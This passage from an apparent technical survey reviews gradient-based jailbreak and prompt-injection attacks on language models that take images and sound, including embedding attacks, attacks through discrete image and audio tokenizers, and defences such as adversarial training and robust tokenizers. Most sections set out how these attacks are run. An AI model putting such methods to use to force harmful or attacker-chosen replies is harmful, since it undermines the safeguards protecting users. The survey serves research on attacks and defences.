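ZO-SPSA is weaker evidence for this than its success rates suggest. Its loss fluctuated within a band instead of falling steadily, and longer runs didn't reliably produce more toxic replies. The results also depended surprisingly little on which model the attack had used. LLaVA gave toxic continuations to 9% of test prompts with a clean picture and to between 61% and 62% with adversarial pictures, whether the researchers had optimised them on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP.

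A picture optimized to lower LLaVA's own loss should have an advantage on LLaVA. The researchers compared their pictures with clean ones but not with random noise of the same size, so some of the rise may have had little to do with the estimated gradients.

Guan and colleagues call the attack black-box, but it needs the probability the model assigns to a set of harmful replies chosen in advance. A chat service that returns only text doesn't reveal that probability.

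### Embeddings that no text produces

Zou and colleagues had noticed informally that attacks became easy once they optimised embeddings that didn't have to match real tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) measured this on four open text-only models: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. The attack added between one and 20 free embeddings after a harmful request, then used gradient descent to adjust them all at once, with no limit on their size, until the reply opened by agreeing.

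The attack took nine steps on average to get an agreeing reply, making it roughly 10,000 times as fast as GCG. An embedding attack tailored to a single request succeeded almost every time on all four models, even with only one free embedding.

Those rates count a request as answered if any version of the attack, at any step, got a harmful reply. In one setting on Llama 2, this rule gave 100%, but counting only the first version that produced the agreeing opening gave 68.5%. The scoring also checked for refusal phrases, so it could count nonsense as compliance. However, the attacks produced fluent replies, and a toxicity classifier found significantly more harmful content than usual on three of the four models.

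Extra embeddings helped on Llama 2, but on the other three models they made no considerable difference to attacks on single requests. On Vicuna, the success rate of one attack meant to cover many requests fell from 87% to 71%. More numbers therefore didn't give more control on every task. But one embedding in these models already has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits, about 200 times as much as a 20-token suffix. The experiment indicates that a jailbreak needs no more than one embedding, though it doesn't show how much less would be enough.

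Embedding attacks might be fast only because they take small steps, or also because they can end on vectors that match no token. Geisler and colleagues' text attack also takes small steps but has to end on real text. It was at most ten times faster than GCG, a far smaller speedup than Schwinn and colleagues reported for embedding attacks. Most of the speedup from embedding attacks therefore seems to come from not having to return to real tokens.

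That still leaves open whether unusual vectors can do things that text can't. Schwinn and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6% of their quiz questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The best embedding attack raised the retrained model's score to 30.9%, counting a question as answered if any attempt got it right. Asking in ordinary text and sampling 100 varied answers to each question did nearly as well on this task, reaching 27.8%.

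### Turning a picture back into text

A more direct test is to find a successful set of vectors, replace each one with a real token, and see whether the attack survives. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, did this with pictures, because they wanted a faster way to find text jailbreaks. Their method has three steps:

1. Connect an image encoder to Llama 2 without changing Llama 2, and optimise a picture with PGD until the model agrees to harmful requests.
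2. Take the vectors that the encoder produces from that picture, and list the few tokens whose embeddings are closest to each one.
3. Draw several strings at random from those lists, and use them as text suffixes on the original Llama 2, with no picture.

GCG took 11.2 hours to find a suffix for one category of harmful request, and this method took 0.37 hours. The table gives the share of unseen requests that Llama 2 answered with each kind of text suffix added to the request, averaged over nine categories. "Direct embeddings" means that the researchers optimised the embeddings without an image encoder and then replaced them with the nearest tokens.

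| Source of the text suffix | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| PEZ | 0% |
| Direct embeddings, converted | 33% |
| AutoPrompt | 71% |
| GCG | 75% |
| Picture, converted | 85% |

The original pictures got answers to 80% of the same requests, so the text appeared to work better than the vectors it came from. Converting vectors to their nearest tokens can't add anything useful, so the gain must come from how successes were counted. The method tries several strings for each category and pools the results, which Niu and colleagues say improves the result because each string has some chance of working. GCG had only one suffix per category. The success rate of a single converted string would show how much the conversion loses, but the published comparison gives only the pooled rate.

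Niu and colleagues argue that their pictures convert well because the encoder learned to match images with text, which keeps its output near real words. To support this, they measured the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between each vector and the token that replaced it. They report 0.47 for the directly optimised embeddings and 5.02 for the pictures. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the second figure is wrong. If it is a misprint for 0.502, the pictures' vectors were hardly closer to real tokens than the directly optimised embeddings were.

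Their argument also seems to conflict with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' failure to find any picture whose vectors came close to those of a written instruction. But a jailbreak suffix doesn't need a specific meaning, so many strings may work, and the picture may only have to guide the search towards a promising set of tokens.

The choice of tokens did matter when Niu and colleagues used the strings on other models. Strings built from Llama 2's vocabulary never worked on ChatGLM, a Chinese open model with a different tokenizer. When they converted the same kind of vectors into strings with ChatGLM's own tokenizer, 15% to 43% of requests succeeded, depending on the category.

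### What each target requires

The attacker's goal determines how much of the gap comes from the difference in how many numbers the attacker can change. If the goal is to make the model output long, arbitrary text, that difference explains nearly all of the gap, because a text suffix can't hold enough information to specify the output, however good the search is.

A jailbreak requires much less control. Suppose that one suffix in a billion gets a chatbot to answer a particular request. Picking out such a suffix takes about 30 bits, or two tokens, and a 20-token suffix has 312 bits. An attack that fails has therefore probably missed a working suffix, as ARCA did in most of the GPT-2 test cases.

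For jailbreaks, most of the gap between continuous inputs and text is in how much searching the attack takes. Much of that difference comes from being able to change a continuous input in small steps. Part of it also comes from the freedom to use vectors that match no real token, because rounding to real tokens undoes much of the progress that small steps make. Success rates can still end up close, as they did in Bailey and colleagues' test on harmful requests.

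It is harder to tell why text attacks fail when the target output is precise but short. For example, Bailey and colleagues' images could make a model produce an email command, but GCG never did with 32 tokens. Thirty-two tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary carry about 479 bits, which is probably enough to specify a short command, so GCG may have failed because its search didn't find a text that works. But it is also possible that no 32-token text produces the command, and that only vectors outside the vocabulary do.

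An experiment could separate these possibilities by limiting how far the attacker's embeddings can be from those of real tokens, then gradually tightening the limit. If success on the email command fell sharply while ordinary jailbreaks kept working, that would mean the command depends on embeddings that text can't produce.

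## 2024–2026: Models that turn images and sound into tokens

Early-fusion models, such as Meta's Chameleon, turn a picture into tokens from a fixed list instead of feeding an image encoder's vectors straight into the language model. They then look up an embedding for each token, as they do with text. This removes two of the image attacker's advantages. The choice of token has no useful gradient, and a picture can only give the language model vectors from its embedding table. Attacking such a model through a picture might therefore be as hard as attacking it through text.

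### Discrete pixels as a defence

Researchers had already tried to protect image classifiers by making pixels discrete. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaced each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value is above k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Goodfellow, a co-author, had argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are nearly linear, and the encoding was meant to break that linearity.

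The rows have no useful gradient, so the team tested the defence with a gradient attack adapted to discrete codes. They used small colour photographs and a limit of ε = 0.031, about eight brightness steps. The network classified 50% of the attacked photographs correctly, and adversarial training raised that to 79%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that in these tests, adversarial pictures made on a different network, without the defended network's weights, cut its accuracy to 67%, more than the adapted gradient attack did. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so the adapted attack must have been missing solutions.

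They replaced it with an attack that uses a surrogate gradient, the method that had already got speech attacks past MP3 compression. The attack runs the real encoding when it computes the network's output. When it computes the gradient, it pretends that entry k was a smooth ramp:

rₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66, the ramps are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding each one up gives the real code, 1111110000. (The published formula rounds down, which would make every entry zero.) The first six ramps rise when x rises, so the attacker can use their gradient.

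This attack reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training from 50% to 0%. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 80% to 30%, which was worse than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues also got past JPEG compression and a defence that rounds pixels to fewer levels, by computing the gradient as if the compression or rounding left the image unchanged.

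Rounding probably gave so little protection because it didn't reduce the average change to the pixels. If pixel values are spread evenly and the attacker raises each one by 0.031, about 31% of them cross one of the ten thresholds and move by a full level of 0.1, while the other 69% don't change. The average change is still 0.031. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, also from 2018, concluded from theory and experiments that discrete pixels were unlikely to protect classifiers of such photographs.

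Athalye and colleagues also found that the surrogate should replace the real operation only in the gradient. When they also used the surrogate, a ramp, to compute the output, the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective, because it was optimising images for a different network from the one it was attacking.

### The nearest entry in a codebook

Early-fusion models don't round each pixel separately. They typically use vector quantisation, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built into a neural network for images and sound. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and the quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook:

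k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖

Here z is the encoder's vector and eⱼ is entry j of the codebook. Only the number k needs to be passed on, and it serves as a token.

Suppose a codebook has two entries, A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0), and the encoder's vector for one part of a picture is (0.3, 0.1). The nearest entry is A. If the attacker slightly changes some pixels and moves the vector to (0.31, 0.1), A is still nearest, so nothing after the quantiser changes and the slope is zero. The output changes only when the first number passes 0.5 and B becomes the nearest entry.

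Anyone who trains such a network has the same problem, because the encoder needs a gradient to learn. Van den Oord and colleagues calculate the gradient with respect to the codebook entry that the quantiser chose, then copy it unchanged to the encoder's vector. This copying, called straight-through estimation, works because the vector and the entry have the same number of dimensions. In the example, if the loss would fall when the first number of A increased, the copied gradient would push the encoder's vector to the right, towards B. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective.

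The copied gradient only estimates the effect of a jump to B, just as GCG's slopes only estimate the effect of a swap. But an image attacker has an advantage over a text attacker. As the vector moves from 0.3 to 0.5, every version of the picture is valid, and the attacker can run each one through the real model. Between two tokens, a text attacker has only a mixture of them, which can't be typed as input.

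Vector quantisation also discards a lot of information. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed pictures of 128 by 128 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 512, which cut the number of bits by a factor of about 43, and the reconstructed pictures looked only slightly blurrier. They wanted the tokens to keep important features, such as objects, and drop noise and imperceptible detail. They didn't test the tokenizer against adversarial noise, though it might be expected to remove that as well.

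### Pictures for Chameleon

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon, then the only open early-fusion family. Chameleon's encoder turns a picture into 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each, and a quantiser turns each vector into a token. An attacker can't copy the gradient straight from the language model's embeddings to these vectors, because each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

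The researchers trained two small networks, which they call tokenizer shortcuts, to stand in for the quantiser. The embedding shortcut predicts the embedding that the language model would have looked up. The one-hot shortcut predicts the probability that the quantiser would have chosen each token, and gives the language model the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. With either shortcut, gradient descent could adjust the pixels until the model was likely to begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. The attack did not limit how much the picture could change.

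The test used 80 requests, each with its own picture or text. The table gives the success rates with the shortcut in place and with the real tokenizer restored after the pictures were finished.

| Attack | With the shortcut | With the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0% |
| Picture, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Text (GCG), 20 tokens | – | 63.8% |
| No attack | – | 2.5% |

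Rando and colleagues compare the 71.3% with GCG's 63.8% and conclude that image attacks outperform text attacks. The difference is six requests out of 80, which could easily be chance. More importantly, the two figures come from different models. The GCG figure is for Chameleon as Meta released it, while the image figure is for a version whose tokenizer the researchers had replaced.

An attacker running a private copy of the model could install the shortcut, but could also change the weights. Rando and colleagues tried a method of that kind, which removes the internal signal behind refusals, and it reached 81.3%. An attacker sending a picture to someone else's copy has to get past the real tokenizer, and there the best pictures worked on 13 fewer requests than GCG did.

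The two shortcuts probably gave different results because they allow different vectors. The embedding shortcut can output any vector, which in effect turns Chameleon into an adapter-based model, so the optimisation can settle on vectors that match no token. None of the resulting pictures still worked with real tokens. The one-hot shortcut produces mixtures that stay closer to real tokens, and two-thirds of its successful pictures still worked.

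The one-hot shortcut learned to predict the quantiser's choice so confidently that it gave nearly all the probability to one token, and the gradient for every other token vanished. Without a correction for this, the attack succeeded on 12.9% of requests with the shortcut and on none with the real tokenizer.

Rando and colleagues therefore flattened the probabilities. With mild flattening, the attack succeeded about as often with the shortcut (34.7%) as with the real tokenizer (36.0%). Stronger flattening gave the 71.3% and 47.5% in the table, and the strongest flattening they tried gave 25.6% and 0%. Flatter probabilities give better gradients but make the stand-in less like the quantiser, and this attack used the stand-in for both the gradient and the output.

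Athalye and colleagues advised running the real operation for the output and using the stand-in only for the gradient. That would remove the need to compromise, so 47.5% may well be an underestimate of how vulnerable Chameleon is to images.

One picture can also work for many requests. Rando and colleagues optimised pictures on ten requests and tested them on the other 80. The success rate was 72.5% through the embedding shortcut and 53.8% through the one-hot shortcut, compared with 50.0% for GCG. The paper's abstract gives the 72.5% figure, but pictures optimised for a single request through that type of shortcut all failed with the real tokenizer.

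The pictures didn't work on other models either. They never succeeded on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon, and on a version of LLaVA they succeeded on 10% of requests, compared with 8.8% without an attack. GCG's texts did somewhat better. The best one succeeded on 41.3% of requests on the same version of LLaVA, though another, optimised on more requests, succeeded on only 7.5%.

### What a picture costs to optimise

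The image attack may still be cheaper than GCG. Successful runs of both took around 100 steps. Each step of the image attack runs the model forwards and backwards once over the picture's 1,024 tokens, while each step of GCG runs it backwards once and forwards 512 times over 20 tokens. Rando and colleagues assume that processing a token backwards costs three times as much as processing it forwards. If processing one token forwards costs one unit, the totals are

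picture: 100 × 1,024 × (1 + 3) = 409,600

GCG: 100 × 20 × (512 + 3) = 1,030,000

GCG therefore costs about 2.5 times as much in total, and about 130 times as much for each token that the attacker controls.

Rando and colleagues put the total at three times as much. They count about 20,000 backward operations for GCG, but 100 steps over 20 tokens come to only 2,000. Correcting this lowers GCG's total by about 5%, because nearly all of its computation is forward runs. Most of the difference between 2.5 and 3 comes from rounding.

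The count also leaves out the tokens of the request and the target reply, which both attacks have to process. With 40 such tokens, GCG would take about 3.1 million units and the image attack about 426,000, a ratio of about seven. The count also ignores the image encoder and the shortcut, which only the image attack has to run. These figures are for pictures that work with the shortcut in place, and making one that works through the real tokenizer might take more steps.

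### Choosing the sounds first

Some speech models also turn their input into tokens. SpeechGPT, an early open one, assigns each short frame of sound to the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres. Kang, Xu and Li (2024), in *AdvWave*, attacked it without a surrogate gradient by splitting the problem in two:

1. Ignore the recording, and search for a sequence of audio tokens that makes the model begin its reply as the attacker wants.
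2. Use gradient descent to adjust the recording until the encoder's vector for each frame is closer to the chosen centre than to any other, by some margin.

The first stage searches over discrete tokens, as in an attack on text. The second stage measures distances before any rounding, so every step from the sound samples to the loss is differentiable. Because the stages are separate, the first-stage search doesn't account for which sounds are possible. It may choose a sequence of tokens that no recording produces, or that no recording produces while sounding natural enough, and the second stage can then only approximate that sequence.

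Kang and colleagues report an average success rate 40% higher than that of text attacks read aloud by a speech synthesiser. However, this average is weak evidence about token-based models, because two of the three models it covers, Qwen2-Audio and Llama-Omni, feed continuous vectors to the language model.

SpeechGPT was also harder to attack because it often repeats the spoken input before answering, so a target reply that starts with the answer doesn't fit its usual pattern. Kang and colleagues therefore asked each model a harmless version of the request and copied the form of its reply in the target.

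### Thirteen speech models

Chen and colleagues compared the designs more directly by using AudioHijack, their prompt-injection attack on audio-language models, to attack 13 open models. Nine feed continuous vectors to the language model, three feed it only tokens, and one, Kimi-Audio, feeds it both.

For the models that use tokens, they needed a surrogate gradient. As with Chameleon, they couldn't copy the gradient across the quantiser, because the encoder's vectors and the language model's embeddings have different sizes. Instead they gave every entry in the codebook a weight that depends on its distance from the encoder's vector:

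wₖ = exp((gₖ − dₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((gⱼ − dⱼ)/τ)

Here dₖ is the distance to entry k, gₖ is a small random number, and τ sets how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose three entries are at distances 1, 2 and 4. With τ = 1 and no randomness, their weights are about 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. If the vector moves slightly towards the second entry, the second weight rises smoothly, so the attacker has a gradient to follow even though the nearest entry hasn't changed.

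AudioHijack uses these weights only to compute the gradient. The language model still receives the embedding of one whole token, as in ordinary use. This follows Athalye and colleagues' advice and avoids the compromise that limited the attack on Chameleon, because the weights can be spread evenly without changing the language model's input.

Chen and colleagues optimised each attack to force a fixed reply, then tested it on 100 user instructions not used in the optimisation. Two of the three models that use only tokens, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, resisted the attacks no better than the models with continuous vectors. The attacks' average success rates were around 90% or higher on every design except SpeechGPT. On SpeechGPT, the exact reply appeared 23% to 57% of the time, depending on the type of reply, and the model behaved as the attacker intended 15% to 42% of the time.

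Chen and colleagues used 3,000 optimisation steps on the models that use only tokens and 2,000 on the others. They fixed these numbers in advance, so the difference doesn't measure how much harder the token models were to attack, and 2,000 steps might have been enough.

Chen and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to its vocabulary of about 1,000 audio tokens, which they say leaves the attack less room to search. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio each have more than 16,300. But the difference is modest when measured in bits. A SpeechGPT token carries about 10 bits and a token from either of the other models carries about 14, so the smaller vocabulary reduces the attacker's choice at each position by less than a third.

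The distance between entries may matter more than the number of bits. If the same range of sounds is divided among fewer entries, each entry covers a wider range, and the encoder's vector has to move further before the token changes. AudioHijack had to make its changes sound like natural echo, so it couldn't move the vector very far. If distance is what matters, a small vocabulary would protect a model from quiet changes but much less from loud ones.

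But SpeechGPT differs from the other two models in more than its vocabulary. It also tends to repeat its input, which could also have lowered the success rate, since AudioHijack forces the same reply whatever the user says. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train several copies of one model that differ only in codebook size and attack them all in the same way.

### Which parts of a recording matter

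A tokenised recording gives the attacker one position for each short stretch of sound, but the positions may not matter equally. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sparse Tokens Suffice* on Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba. Their "audio tokens" are continuous vectors inside the encoder, not entries in a codebook. Each one depends on a known stretch of the recording, so they could add up the squared gradients of the samples in that stretch.

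A recording had about 60 of these vectors on average. During the attack, the ten most influential accounted for 92% of the total influence, and the single most influential for 23%.

They then ran a jailbreak attack that changed only the most influential stretches at each step. Qwen3-Omni answered 87% of the harmful requests when every stretch could change and 86% when only a quarter could change at each step, though the restricted attack needed 26% more steps. The rate fell to 67% with a tenth and 38% with a twentieth. On Qwen2.5-Omni, restricting changes to a quarter lowered the rate more, from 65% to 53%.

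The attack may still have changed much more than a quarter of the recording in total, because it chose new stretches at each of its hundreds of steps. When Fang and colleagues instead ran the full attack and then deleted its changes outside the most influential quarter, the success rate fell to 1%.

They also retested AdvWave on three models that take continuous vectors. It succeeded on 45% of requests on Qwen3-Omni, 4% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 68% on Llama-Omni. Llama-Omni answered 49% of the spoken requests without any attack. These results don't test AdvWave's method for token models, because none of the three needs it.

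If models with real audio tokens concentrate their gradients in the same way, an attacker would need to change only a few tokens at a time. This would make token attacks easier, because the attacker would use the gradient to predict the effect of fewer changes at once. Nobody has shown this concentration in such a model yet, and we can't infer it from Fang and colleagues' measurements.

### What the attacker loses

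Turning an image into tokens removes most of the information an attacker could put into it. The one-hot shortcut for Chameleon has 16,384 entries per position, so each image token carries at most 14 bits and a whole picture about 14,300, less than a quarter of the 65,536 bits in a single free embedding. But the picture still holds about 46 times as much as a 20-token suffix, and a jailbreak seems to need far less than either.

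The attacker can't use all of that information, because not every sequence of tokens comes from a picture. Someone typing text can put any token in any position, but an image attacker gets only the combinations that the encoder produces. This could make a token model harder to attack through a picture than through text of the same length, but here the picture has 1,024 positions and the text has 20.

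Limiting a model to vectors from its embedding table also seems to make some attacks harder. This is the most likely reason the success rate of the embedding shortcut's pictures fell from 70% to zero. But GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have the same limit, and AudioHijack succeeded on them about as often as on models without it. So an attack can force a fixed reply without using vectors from outside the table.

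The attacker can still change the image or sound in small steps, and every intermediate version is a valid input. A surrogate gradient only has to point roughly in the right direction, because the attacker can run the real tokenizer after each step to see which tokens come out. Training the tokenizer so that small changes to a picture rarely change its tokens could make the surrogate less useful, and this is a stronger defence than a missing gradient.

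The evidence is better for sound than for images. AudioHijack made changes that were hard to hear and attacked models with their real tokenizers. The image attacks on Chameleon could change pixels without limit, yet they did worse than text attacks once the real tokenizer was restored. A fairer test on Chameleon would keep the real tokenizer in the forward pass throughout the optimisation, use the one-hot shortcut only for the gradient, and repeat the attack at several limits on pixel changes (ε).

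## 2018–2026: Defending image and audio inputs

Developers can also use gradient attacks for defense, by calculating a harmful change to every picture in a training set and training the model to give the right answer anyway. This is much more practical for pictures than for text, because a strong attack takes a few passes through the model for a picture and hundreds of thousands for a text. But the protection only covers changes up to a chosen size, and people attacking their own chatbot have no reason to keep their changes small.

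### Training against the worst change

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues described this kind of training as a game between two players. One player changes each picture x by some amount δ, within the budget ε, to make the loss as high as possible. The other adjusts the weights θ to make that worst-case loss as low as possible. With y for the correct label and E for the average over the training pictures, the problem is

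min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of pictures, adversarial training first uses PGD to find a perturbation δ that raises the loss on each picture, keeping the weights constant. It then updates the weights with one ordinary training step on the changed pictures. An attack of k steps needs k forward and backward passes, and the update needs one more, so training takes about k + 1 times as much computing as usual. Mądry and colleagues used a seven-step attack on small photographs, which increased the computing about eightfold.

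PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and a network trained on a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one. But if Mądry and colleagues were right that no gradient attack does much better than PGD, a network that resists PGD should also resist other gradient attacks.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. Suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs by one strong feature that differs by 1 between them, or by 1,000 faint features that each differ by 0.01. A weight of 1 on the strong feature, or 0.1 on every faint one, separates cats from dogs by a score of 1. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.03 can shift the strong feature's contribution by only 0.03, but can shift the faint features' total by 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 3, enough to make the classifier label any cat a dog. Adversarial training therefore moves weight away from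 the faint features, even though they help classify unattacked pictures.

### The best robust classifiers

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack that can change each picture by up to a fixed amount. Its maintainers test models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and list a lower figure if someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model.

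The top network for CIFAR-10 in the leaderboard's April 2026 version comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best AutoAttack result on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, is from Swin-L, a large vision network, with an add-on called MeanSparse.

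| Classifier | Test and budget | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Attacks make each of the two best classifiers mislabel about 21% of the pictures it normally gets right. The share was 49% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 100% for the undefended one. Any wrong label counts as a success, so an attacker who needs one particular label would succeed less often.

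The improvement took a lot of data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 for each of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. They still describe the problem as unsolved, because accuracy under attack remains below the nearly 100% that the best classifiers reach on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

Defending a network lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than the table suggests. The gap there is only one percentage point, but Bunzel points out that robustness papers rarely give a fair baseline. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%, so Bartoldson and colleagues' network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred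 classes.

The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse seemed to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.7% to 75.3% under AutoAttack. An attack with a surrogate gradient reduced it to 73.1%, which is lower than the network's accuracy without MeanSparse. Swin-L alone scored 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, so MeanSparse may not have helped there either.

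That Swin-L figure is from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether robust classifiers categorize pictures as people do. The researchers used an image generator and a gradient-free search to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust classifiers confidently put in different categories. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. The four classifiers in the search agreed with individual people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but the design nearly guarantees this. When two classifiers choose opposite categories, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so their average agreement must be about 50%.

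The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers were not used to make the pictures. Their labels matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A classifier can therefore be stable within ε of ordinary photographs and still misclassify pictures further away, which an attacker can exploit if allowed to submit any picture.

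### Training the encoder of a larger model

Adversarially training a whole vision-language model would take a lot of computation, because every attack step would run the language model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by training only CLIP, an image encoder that many such models use. Their method doesn't need labels or captions. It trains the encoder to produce nearly the same vectors for an attacked picture as the original encoder produced for the clean one. The language model can then use the new encoder without retraining.

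Other defences for such models adjust prompts. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 68.9% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 on pet-breed photographs, after training on only 16 pictures per class with attacks at ε = 1/255. The researchers used two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set might have lowered that figure.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, applied Schlarmann and colleagues' idea to the encoders that turn pictures into tokens. They began with a cheap attack. With hᵢ(x) for the vector that the encoder gives at position i before rounding it to a codebook entry, the attacker solves

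max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²

The attack pushes the vectors as far as possible from their original positions, and many of them then round to different tokens. The attacker doesn't need the codebook, the correct answer or the language model, which typically has 10 to 100 times as many parameters as the tokenizer. On one tokenizer, at ε = 4/255, successful attacks changed about 127 of a picture's 128 tokens.

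The defender trains against the same attack. If h′ is the encoder in training and h the original, the objective is

min E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} Σᵢ ‖h′ᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖² ]

Rounding helps the defender here because any new vector close enough to the old one rounds to the same token.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy for UniTok, a tokenizer that can also classify images. The low-compute attack is the one described above. The strong attack is AutoAttack, which the researchers ran on the whole classifier with a surrogate gradient for the rounding.

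| Tokenizer | No attack | Strong, 4/255 | Cheap, 4/255 | Cheap, 8/255 | Cheap, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 66.9% | 10.5% | 62.5% | 17.7% | 0.8% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 58.3% | 23.6% | 61.5% | 42.9% | 3.8% |
| Trained at 12/255 | 50.4% | 25.6% | 53.0% | 49.8% | 11.1% |
| Trained at 16/255 | 42.3% | 23.6% | 44.2% | 43.7% | 19.6% |

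The original tokenizer had no protection, and the strong attack reduced its accuracy to zero with a change of just 2/255. The attack on Chameleon had left some doubt about whether discrete image tokens protect a model, because its images worked less well than text attacks once the real tokenizer was restored. The UniTok attacks used the real tokenizer throughout and needed only tiny changes, but they aimed for a wrong label, which is easier than getting a harmful reply.

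Training at 8/255 preserved 23.6% accuracy against the strong attack at 4/255, which still succeeded on about 60% of the pictures the tokenizer normally got right. Protection collapsed once the attacker used about twice the training budget. Training at 16/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by 25 points and gave no more protection at 4/255 than training at 8/255.

The true limits are probably lower than the last two columns suggest, because the low-compute attack is weak against a trained tokenizer. For the tokenizer trained at 8/255, accuracy at 4/255 was 61.5% under the low-compute attack and 23.6% under the strong one. The 61.5% is higher than the accuracy without an attack, perhaps because the researchers used different samples of pictures. With a smaller family of tokenizers, the low-compute attack didn't change any tokens after training at 8/255, but AutoAttack still reduced accuracy on an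 easy set of pictures from 90% to 49%. Since the model receives only the tokens, AutoAttack must have changed some of them.

The new tokenizers also helped protect a chatbot that Bhagwatkar and colleagues hadn't trained, a vision-language model built on Llama 2. They swapped in the tokenizers, left everything else unchanged, and attacked the whole model. With the original tokenizer, a change of 4/255 reduced average accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures from 66.9% to 6.4%. With the tokenizer trained at 8/255, the same change reduced it from 59.1% to 39.4%.

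They also tried to make the model write a chosen caption. One version of the attack didn't use the language model and only pushed a picture's vectors towards those of a different picture. In their examples, the original model then described the other picture, while the model with the trained tokenizer described the real one. Another version tried to force sentences such as a request to transfer money, and the trained tokenizer blocked that too. They gave no success rates for captions, so the examples can't be compared with Bailey and colleagues' results on exact sentences.

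Training the tokenizer alone took 1.17 seconds per picture at each step, while training it together with a classifier took 2.56 seconds. Joint training gave higher accuracy on the task it trained for, 79% at 2/255, compared with 64% for the tokenizer trained alone. But when the researchers moved the jointly trained tokenizer into another model, that model's accuracy under attack on two image-search tasks was only 10% and 22%, compared with 42% and 48% with the tokenizer trained alone.

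### Cleaning the input

A defender can clean the input instead of changing the model. They can compress a picture or recording, blur it, add random noise, or have a generative model recreate it, to try to remove the attacker's changes along with other fine detail.

*RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, explains why many defences that alter the input aren't eligible for it. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each input. Rounding and much compression leave a zero gradient, random noise makes the output vary, and some redrawing methods run an optimisation to find the closest picture that a generator can produce. *RobustBench* reports that such defences often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

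Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, have repeatedly weakened or broken defences. Athalye and colleagues got past JPEG compression by using a surrogate gradient. An attacker can also ignore the added part of a system and attack the network underneath. For example, the RobustBench leaderboard includes a robust classifier with an extra layer that solves a differential equation. This system had 71.3% robust accuracy against AutoAttack alone. Also testing it on images optimised against the underlying classifier reduced that to 64.2%, lower than the 66.6% the classifier gets without the extra layer.

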